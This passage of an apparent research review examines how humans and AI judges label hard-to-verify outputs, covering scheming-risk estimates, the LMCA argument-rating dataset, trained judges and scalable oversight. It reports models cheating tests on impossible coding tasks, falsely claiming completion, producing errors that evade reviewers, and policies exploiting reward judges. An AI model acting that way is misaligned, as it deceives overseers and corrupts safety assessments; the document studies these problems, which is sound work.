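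Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If one proposal in each pair really was better, their average error rate was at least 23.5%. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that the researchers had discussed and felt strongly about. It reached 77% in the final set of 92 pairs, which included only pairs whose proposals were scored at least two points apart. Discussion corrected some plain mistakes, such as misread proposals. But the researchers also disagreed about whether particular techniques would work, which discussion can't settle the way an experiment can.

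The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs, give or take about 10 points. It matched them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 are part of the 92, it matched them on only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs, well below chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the prompt when judging same-prompt pairs. A consistent difference like this suggests that the model and the researchers use different criteria. Finding out whose criteria are better would require running the proposals.

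### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Bowkis and colleagues examine what could happen if AI agents did most of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. The research would produce an overall estimate of the chance that the new system is "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Setting aside the possibility of sabotage, they argue that honest agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

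The argument's premise is that human judgement on such tasks is systematically flawed, and the support for this is mainly historical, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept that physics recovered from its errors because later experiments exposed them, but point out that this has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. These examples don't show how often AI safety researchers share a mistake now. The disagreement in *TASTE* can't show this either, because researchers who share a mistake agree with each other.

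Bowkis and colleagues then give several reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find than errors in human research. The best supported is that training on human approval discourages the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and the later ones with rubrics found this selection effect on tasks with known answers or stronger graders, although the faults in Wen and colleagues' training setup weaken their evidence.

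Bowkis and colleagues also cite AI-written proofs that were compelling but false, and tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work when they can't do a task. But the figures include only the cases researchers caught, and Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Researchers can only guess how many errors in AI safety research go unnoticed.

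AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the target model that it was being tested. A reviewer who knew to check file names could fix this in seconds. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that are much harder to see. The file-name example is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not report how often such mistakes occur or get past reviewers.

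Making a superintelligent system safe may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns drawn from enormous amounts of data. A human label would be weak evidence of whether such an argument was correct. This is a speculative prediction about future research, and no present experiment tests it directly.

The last concern is that the errors may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before any tests, the system is as likely to be scheming as not. A system that isn't scheming passes every study, while a scheming one passes each study half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose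 there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and that, if so, any system would pass all ten. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

A hundred more studies based on the same theory would leave it at 9%. Reviewers could find every paper correct on its own terms and still be far too confident when they combined them.

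This effect of correlation on combined evidence is well established. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-generated research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of a model share weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model pick up its biases. That is a reasonable inference, but they give no measurements to support it.

### Is progress slower where checking is harder?

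In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) rejects the claim that AI is improving only at tasks with quickly checked answers, such as mathematics and coding. Todd thinks people who believe this mistake AI's weaker performance on other tasks for slower improvement, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify.

The argument is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the standard training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on more verifiable tasks carry over to less verifiable ones. Todd expects four more years of existing trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks, and says that more efficient learning algorithms could bring this much sooner. Finding those algorithms is probably a verifiable task itself.

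Ye and Benton's success with fine-tuned judges supports the first part, although a language model played the expert.

Todd cites evidence from many fields. Models' ratings of philosophical and similar arguments are steadily getting closer to experts' ratings, and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. In January 2026 Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later he said AI agents were taking hours or days to do work that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months.

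Todd reports that AI generated more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books in 2026, and that these books earn about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. On average, each earns a little under half as much as other books. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to writing by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research skill, gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The benchmark defined taste as efficiency, so a researcher who matched an expert's score with half the computing power had twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency had doubled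 about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Growth in final performance scores did not accelerate; they doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Pass-or-fail tests can also hide gradual progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models released over three years. Measuring in finer steps showed a steady trend in what had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a checking program would have had nothing to grade, which would have made the task look unverifiable.

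Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is less optimistic and thinks model performance follows a lower curve on hard-to-verify tasks than on verifiable ones. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord called current models useful but expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others that a non-specialist would miss. He thinks models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to falsify instead of more accurate. Ord bases this on his impression from using the models and has not measured it, but he describes the selection effect that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

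A lower curve is compatible with much of Todd's evidence. If the two curves rise at the same rate, hard-to-verify tasks lag by a fixed time, as Todd suggests, but the lag grows if the lower curve is flatter. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, so the disagreement is partly about how much more slowly. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the strongest short-term gains should come on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little original thinking.

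A forecast by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two research skills. The first is judging which small-scale results will hold up at scale, and experiments can check those judgments. The second is judging whether the measured gains have real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If the harder skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029. The model assumes these rates, so it shows how much the difference between the two skills could affect the date, but not which rate is right.

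Some of the dispute comes from grouping different tasks together. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader expects tasks that are merely expensive to verify to be automated much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. Todd's claim that standard methods still work but take longer fits these expensive tasks best. Spending more on labels does not remove a mistake that reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues agree that models already write well, but they class writing as a fuzzy task that people can supervise reliably. They therefore don't expect success at writing to carry over to tasks where human feedback is misleading.

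### Better work that is harder to trust

An AI system can get better at a task while people get worse at telling whether a particular output is right. Suppose the system in the first example improves, so that 700 of its 1,000 plans are sound instead of 500. Its unsound plans also become more convincing, and reviewers now accept 80% of them instead of 30%. Reviewers accept 630 sound plans and 240 unsound ones, so 28% of the accepted plans are unsound, up from 25%, even though the system is much better than before.

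Todd's evidence mostly concerns whether models are improving. Readers' preferences in fiction are close to what publishers want to know, so the labels are good evidence. Experimental results determined the *TasteVal* scores, so no expert had to judge whether a design looked good. On philosophical arguments, the models' scores show that they are getting better at predicting experts' ratings, but if a model matched a human expert in 2028, that would not show that either of them was right.

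Models outperformed experts at designing experiments in Sherburn's benchmark, which scored designs by their results, but agreed poorly with experts' opinions of proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues. Judging proposals may be harder for models than designing experiments, or experts' opinions may be a poor guide to which proposals would succeed. The studies tested different models and different kinds of research, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Sherburn also fixed the research problems in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test the choice of problem, which is harder to score.

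### Waiting for the outcome

Some tasks that can't be verified when people label them can be verified later, once it is known whether a forecast came true or a research plan produced a result. A developer who records the labels now and the outcomes later can measure how the labels relate to the truth, which can't be done with the calibration set alone.

The usual practice is to test only the accepted plans. If researchers carried out all 600 accepted plans from the first example, they would find that 450 were sound, but learn nothing about the 400 that reviewers had rejected. To estimate the overall share of sound plans, they also need to carry out a random sample of the rejected ones. If 5 out of 40 were sound, the estimate would be 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, which is correct. Organisations rarely want to spend money on plans that their own experts have rejected, but without such trials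 they cannot find out how many sound plans their reviewers reject.

Outcomes can be poor measures too. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This test doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions of the proposals, but it measures how well a model predicts what researchers will do. A brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly, and a mistaken idea that many researchers pursued would score well, as proposals for further research on the aether would have in 1880.

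*TastyBench* measures research quality by how fast a paper gains citations. Near-frontier models were bad at predicting this rate from paper summaries, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality. Citations also depend on fashion, the authors' reputations and how many people work in the field.

Another limitation is that outcomes arrive late. If a research plan takes a year to carry out, the results show how well reviewers judged last year's policy, but the current policy may mislead them more easily. To avoid the wait, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, so that researchers have the answers but the model hasn't been trained on them. This works only for questions that somebody has already answered.

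### Outcomes that are unsafe to wait for

Some decisions can't be checked against their outcomes without risking the disaster they were meant to prevent. Charlie Griffin wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but patients may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

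Griffin argues that developers have many intermediate options when making AI more capable. They could train a system to make money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and then to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but a mistake need not be catastrophic. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a document about company culture, may eventually affect profits, and a good research idea eventually improves benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that getting this feedback is fairly safe, and the resulting system may still be unsafe.

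Research on keeping a superintelligent system under control may have no such intermediate options. The safe alternatives to releasing the system are indirect, and one of them, rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators, has the same problem as the research plans.

This limits how far Todd's argument applies. Lawyers, investors and publishers can use AI, see what goes wrong and correct it, so slow feedback may delay progress without preventing it. A developer cannot use the same process to decide whether a system is safe to release for the first time. Todd's argument could therefore hold for most of the economy even if Bowkis and colleagues are right about this decision.

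The problem is more serious if AI improves abruptly. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can compare reviewers' safety verdicts on earlier systems with how those systems behaved in use, and estimate how often the verdicts were wrong. That record is less useful after a large jump in capability, because the new system may fail in ways that its predecessors could not.

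## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments as a test case

No later event will settle a philosophical question such as whether utilitarianism is true. The fullest documented attempt to label outputs in a field of this kind is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset built by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It contains arguments about philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI risk, with experts' ratings of their quality.

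Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions like these conceptual. They rate individual arguments because they are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when the rater knows what has already been said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much total wellbeing as possible. Bob objects that the theory fails when the total is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this is a sensible objection, and that it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had limited the theory to finite cases.

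The project also assumes that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions. In support, Cooper and colleagues observe that people normally weigh arguments to reach a philosophical view, but they acknowledge that philosophers have settled few major debates this way. A judge could therefore rate arguments very well without bringing anyone closer to an answer.

### Positions, critiques and ratings

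Each item in LMCA pairs a position, which may be one sentence or a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it. Books were the largest source of positions in the 2025 version, followed by magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated a large number, had its best automated judges rate them, and picked critiques on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges rated highly, whether or not those ratings were correct.

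A rater gives each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
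| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position has two independent reasons for its conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true and each sufficient on its own. The conclusion is 75% likely. Removing one reason would lower this to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique makes the reason half as likely, its strength is 0.5 and it refutes about 17% of the position.

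Raters start with this product as the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength. If a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

### The is-ought example

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have considered impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

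According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what somebody believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise. Aunt Dahlia's beliefs can't all be true unless Bertie has the obligation she believes he has. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

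Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique 0.9. It identified the premise as describing a belief, but still classified the premise as moral because the belief contains a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning.

Even in this clear case, the human labels contain a slip. Both critiques open by saying that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". All three raters gave the good critique full marks for correctness, so they must have accepted that sentence. Yet two of them gave the mistaken critique 0 for correctness, which under the rubric means that every statement in it is wrong.

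### Two ways to score a model

The first scoring rule in the 2025 paper, the weighted pairwise ranking error, checks whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. If *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are a person's overall scores for two critiques, the error on one position is

$$\text{ranking error} = \frac{1}{\text{number of pairs}}\sum_{\text{pairs in the wrong order}} |h_i-h_j|$$

A tie in the model's scores counts as half an error, and the final figure is the average over all positions. Reversing two critiques that a person scored 0 and 1 adds a penalty of 1, while reversing two scored 0.45 and 0.43, a difference that may be noise, adds only 0.02.

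Only the order of the ratings matters under this rule. If Opus 4 had given the good is-ought critique 0.95, it would have had no ranking error on the pair, even though its rating of the mistaken one was almost as wrong as possible.

The second rule measures that kind of mistake. It takes the absolute difference, Δ, between the model's score and the person's on each part of the rubric, and combines them:

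$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}$$

Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, gave the mistaken critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1 and 0.9, and matched her other scores. Opus 4's error is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. The rule uses the product of centrality and strength because raters often can't tell whether a critique strongly attacks a minor claim or weakly attacks a major one. If the human rater found the critique too unclear to interpret, only the clarity and overall scores count.

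GPT-5 did best on both rules in 2025, with a ranking error of 0.080 and an average error of 0.211 on the second rule. Random scores had a ranking error of 0.173, a little over twice GPT-5's.

### How much depends on one rater

Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. The table shows the rating time this implies, using figures for the later version that Cooper and colleagues published with the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

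| | 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |
| Rating time at 5–15 minutes each | 122–365 hours | 178–535 hours |

The true total is higher because long essays take longer, and because these hours leave out the time spent writing critiques, rechecking ratings and discussing them.

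Cooper rated about 99% of the critiques in each version. The newer version has only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, over half, have just one rating. For most of the dataset, a model's agreement with the expert ratings is therefore only its agreement with Cooper.

Relying on one expert's rating can matter a lot on individual items. For example, one position holds that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and argues that it is strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If only Cooper had rated it, a model that answered 0.73 would appear to be wrong by 0.38, despite being close to the other three experts' ratings.

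Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest automated judges. This finds slips efficiently, but it tends to raise the judges' measured accuracy, because any rating Cooper changes is likely to move towards theirs.

The rating software hides who wrote each critique, but raters can often recognise a model's style. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the team are nearly always strong. A judge could therefore score well by learning to recognise the team's writing style.

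### Ratings before and after discussion

The team used the group rating and discussion sessions mentioned earlier to find out how reliable the ratings were. Four people rated all 52 critiques in the test, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. They then discussed their differences and revised their scores. They were instructed to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed.

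The table compares each person's ratings with the group's average final rating, using the second scoring rule. The ranges run from the person closest to the average to the person furthest from it.

| | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| People before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| People after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

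On the full set, GPT-5's ratings were further from the final average than any person's had been before discussion. On the smaller set, they were about as far from it as those of the most distant person. These samples are small, and the margin of error on the human figures before discussion is up to 0.073 for the smaller set.

The comparison also favours the people, because each person's final ratings form part of the average. Comparing individuals with one another avoids this. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they rated, again less than GPT-5 did. In 2025, people still predicted Cooper's ratings better than the best model did, but not by a wide margin.

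Large disagreements most often arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Disagreements about correctness were easy to fix, and often arose because a rater had misjudged how much of a critique was true.

Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. A gap of 0.3 is still large in a dataset whose average overall score is only slightly above 0.3. Three larger disagreements remained. One was over the comparison between the two people without legs, which depends on the reader's intuitions. Another was over a critique of a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters could not agree on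 how far the proposal already accounted for that objection. In the third, each side found the other's reading of the text implausible.

### Does agreement after discussion show accuracy?

The raters' scores could have converged because discussion corrected their mistakes, or because the raters persuaded one another to adopt the same assumptions. Cooper's ratings provide some evidence for the first explanation. She rechecked nearly all of them before seeing anyone else's scores, so pressure from colleagues can't have caused the changes she made. Her average distance from the eventual group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, close to the range that the whole group reached after discussion. Part of that drop occurred because her own ratings count towards the average, but it also suggests that a second careful reading removes a good deal of random error.

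The raters' agreement is stronger evidence for some arguments than for others. Anyone can check whether a premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is factual, and a rater who missed the point can recognise the mistake once someone explains it, so agreement reached this way is good evidence. Raters have nothing comparable to check when an argument rests on intuitions.

Background knowledge causes a similar problem. One position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of this position relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find that view appealing, so the critique seems fairly strong at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to the view. Raters who take those objections into account should give the critique a lower score. The team tried to balance the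 critique's initial appeal against the objections, but didn't always agree on how much weight to give each. Even if a group did agree, its members might only have adopted the same convention.

The test could not detect an assumption that all six raters shared. Four of them were co-authors of the paper, and the test measured ratings against the group's own final average, so the smaller distances after discussion show only that the raters moved closer together. A second group with different philosophical commitments could rate the same 52 critiques and discuss them separately. If the two groups reached similar averages, an assumption specific to the first group would be a less likely explanation for its agreement. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

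The test moderately supports the original premise. Raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on the critique's strength, as the premise predicts. But this is one example, and nobody measured how much the same people disagreed about conclusions in general. Some positions also rest entirely on a contested claim, such as that God exists, so a rater has to take a side on the claim to score a critique that denies it.

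Raters could usually give clear reasons for disagreements near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 versus 0.1. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no concrete reason for a difference. So the labels are probably more reliable for identifying very bad and very good critiques than for ranking those in between.

### Current scores and the ceiling

The August 2026 results use a simpler measure. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues use the agreement between raters to estimate that the best possible ratings would score about 85. Under the formula for noisy labels given earlier, a score of 85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 between two raters.

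That estimate assumes the raters don't share mistakes. A score well above 85 would be suspicious, because it would suggest that the model was predicting the raters' quirks in addition to the quality of the arguments.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A score of 85 on LMCA and perfect scores on the other two tests would give an index score of 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). In August 2026, the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, reached 73.6 ± 2.1. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least about 56. Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were still well below the LMCA ceiling.

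DTBench is much closer to being solved. Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly. The scored questions have right answers, which a second expert checked. Separate questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, do not count towards the score. Models therefore do very well on the parts of decision theory where experts can agree on an answer key, although multiple-choice questions may also be easier than rating arguments.

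Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027. That is several months before the date Todd extrapolated for models to match the experts.

The 2025 results also bear on whether skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to philosophy. Newer and larger models generally rated arguments better, as one would expect if general ability helps. But turning on extended reasoning made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess was that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't transfer well to conceptual questions.

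### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) tests whether a few hundred of these ratings can improve a smaller model. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, for a single digit from 0 to 9 without any written reasoning. They used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, as its rating. If it gave 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, the rating would be 7.4.

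They then trained the model to put most of its probability near the expert's rating. Spreading the target over neighbouring digits keeps the penalty for near misses small, which suits uncertain labels. It also stops the model from expressing a middling rating by splitting its probability between two extremes. This training didn't require experts to write out their reasoning, which would have taken much longer than giving a score.

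The main experiment used five splits of the critiques into training and test sets. At 5 to 15 minutes per critique, rating a training set of 343 would take about 29 to 86 hours. The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the original model in all five splits. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers trained those judges for three passes over the training data, which turned out to be too few. In one of the five divisions, they trained another judge for twelve passes on only 262 critiques and kept the rest of the training data for validation.

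| Ranking error in one division | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three passes, 343 critiques | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve passes, 262 critiques | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer training cut the original model's error in English by about half. In a separate small evaluation, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 when it reasoned in writing and 0.0651 when it did not. The longer-trained judge may therefore be close to Opus in accuracy, but the figures come from different test sets, and the longer run used only one division of the data.

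These results are encouraging for fields where expert labels are scarce. But in Ye and Benton's experiments, fine-tuning a story judge on a small first batch of grades reduced its agreement with the expert. The two judges are only loosely comparable, because the philosophy judge started from a different model and learned to predict a single number instead of a full written assessment.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less. The original Qwen model gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. It gave 42 equally bad critiques written by people an average of 0.62 and scored 10% of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, the judge scored no critique in either group at 0.9 or higher.

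The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. The team also deliberately included some model-written critiques that automated judges overrated, which could explain part of the difference. Lowering every score would have removed the ratings above 0.9 too, but it would not have reduced the ranking error, so the judge must have learned more than just to give lower scores.

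The judge could still have learned to recognise the style of bad critiques, so the researchers had it rate reworded critiques. Its scores hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the original model. On Mandarin translations, the judges trained for three passes did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. The longer run suggests more training may fix this.

Rewording and translation change a critique's vocabulary but can leave its length, structure and level of detail mostly unchanged. The judge could have learned, for instance, that long critiques with worked examples tend to be good, which is often true in this dataset. A harder test would include long, detailed critiques that depend on a subtle mistake and short ones that make a decisive point.

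### Training a policy against the judge

The researchers leave the most important test for later, which is to train a policy to write critiques that the judge rates highly, then check whether experts also find them better. They expect the policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses and consider this a major challenge. As of early December 2026, no results from such a run appear to have been published.

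The results on bad critiques are only somewhat reassuring. The trained judge gave none of the 58 bad model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or higher, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be about 5%. Even if it were 1%, a policy that wrote 100 bad critiques would have a 63% chance of producing at least one that scored 0.9 or higher. Training would then make similar critiques more common.

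If experts rated 100 of the policy's new critiques at each of 20 points during training, the work would take 167 to 500 hours and require almost as many ratings as the whole August 2026 release contains. Some of the ratings should come from people other than Cooper, because Cooper's ratings alone couldn't show whether the policy had learned to argue better or only to satisfy Cooper's standards.

Cooper and colleagues have a cheaper way to measure how well models write critiques. They show a judge the existing critiques of a position with their human ratings, then ask it to rate a new one. They report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate, and hope to add a test of writing to the index. But the critiques came from models that weren't trained against the judge, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how it would perform as a reward model.

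People also disagree about whether developers should improve models' conceptual reasoning at all. Supporters hope it will help AI systems do safety research. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that models are safe today in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. On this view, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and improving this skill would help turn that misalignment into scheming. Supporters acknowledge the risk but expect the benefit to safety research to be larger. Even if a model learned to write better critiques, that would not settle the dispute, because the same skill could help with both safety research and scheming.

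## Ways to extend or replace direct human labelling

Experts could spend hundreds of hours following a single training run on philosophical arguments, and their ratings would still contain any mistake they share. Ye and Benton's training loop uses fewer expert grades, but it too treats the expert's opinion as correct. Other researchers have tried asking people for easier judgments than a verdict on a whole output, such as choosing between two arguments or saying that one answer is wrong. They call this scalable oversight, meaning supervision that still works when an AI system knows more than its supervisors.

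### Raters with AI assistants

When people struggle to check an output alone, a developer can give them an AI assistant that looks for evidence or points out flaws, while leaving the verdict to the person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. Raters recruited online decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these verdicts with labels from a group of high-quality raters.

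The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of runs that agreed became its confidence. On its own, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's votes for those sentences and the assistant's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

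The researchers then showed raters different parts of the assistant's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict gave no clear improvement over working alone, because it helped raters when the assistant was right and misled them when it was wrong. In a further round, majority votes by raters who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. Once raters had more experience, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the assistant's full output made them less accurate.

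An assisted rater can also do worse than someone who simply accepts the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a language model, but the model's answers were right 75% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both options did better when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The models date from 2023, but comparing assisted raters with someone who accepts every AI answer is still a useful test of any new assistant.

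On a task without ground truth, labellers' misplaced trust in AI critiques can look like an improvement in their labels. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four reviewers who rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers' were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped the later reviewers see the paper's real quality, or it may have anchored them to the same opinion. Four ratings of one paper can't show which happened, but a developer who looked only at agreement would assume the labels had improved.

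If the AI that assists raters is also the judge, the calibration set can miss some of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge passes 70% of outputs, and a seventh of those are bad, so the true rate is 60%. Raters who catch all the bad outputs give the right correction of −10 points. If they accept half of the bad outputs because they saw the judge's reasoning, the correction shrinks to −5 points and the estimate becomes 65%. Collecting some labels without assistance would show how much assisted and unassisted raters differ, but not which group was right.

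### Debate as a source of reward labels

In a debate, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has pointed it out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate produces more accurate reward labels when the judge is a weaker language model:

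1. A strong model, acting as the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution.
3. The proposer and critic argue for their positions over two rounds. Neither sees what the other is writing in the current round.
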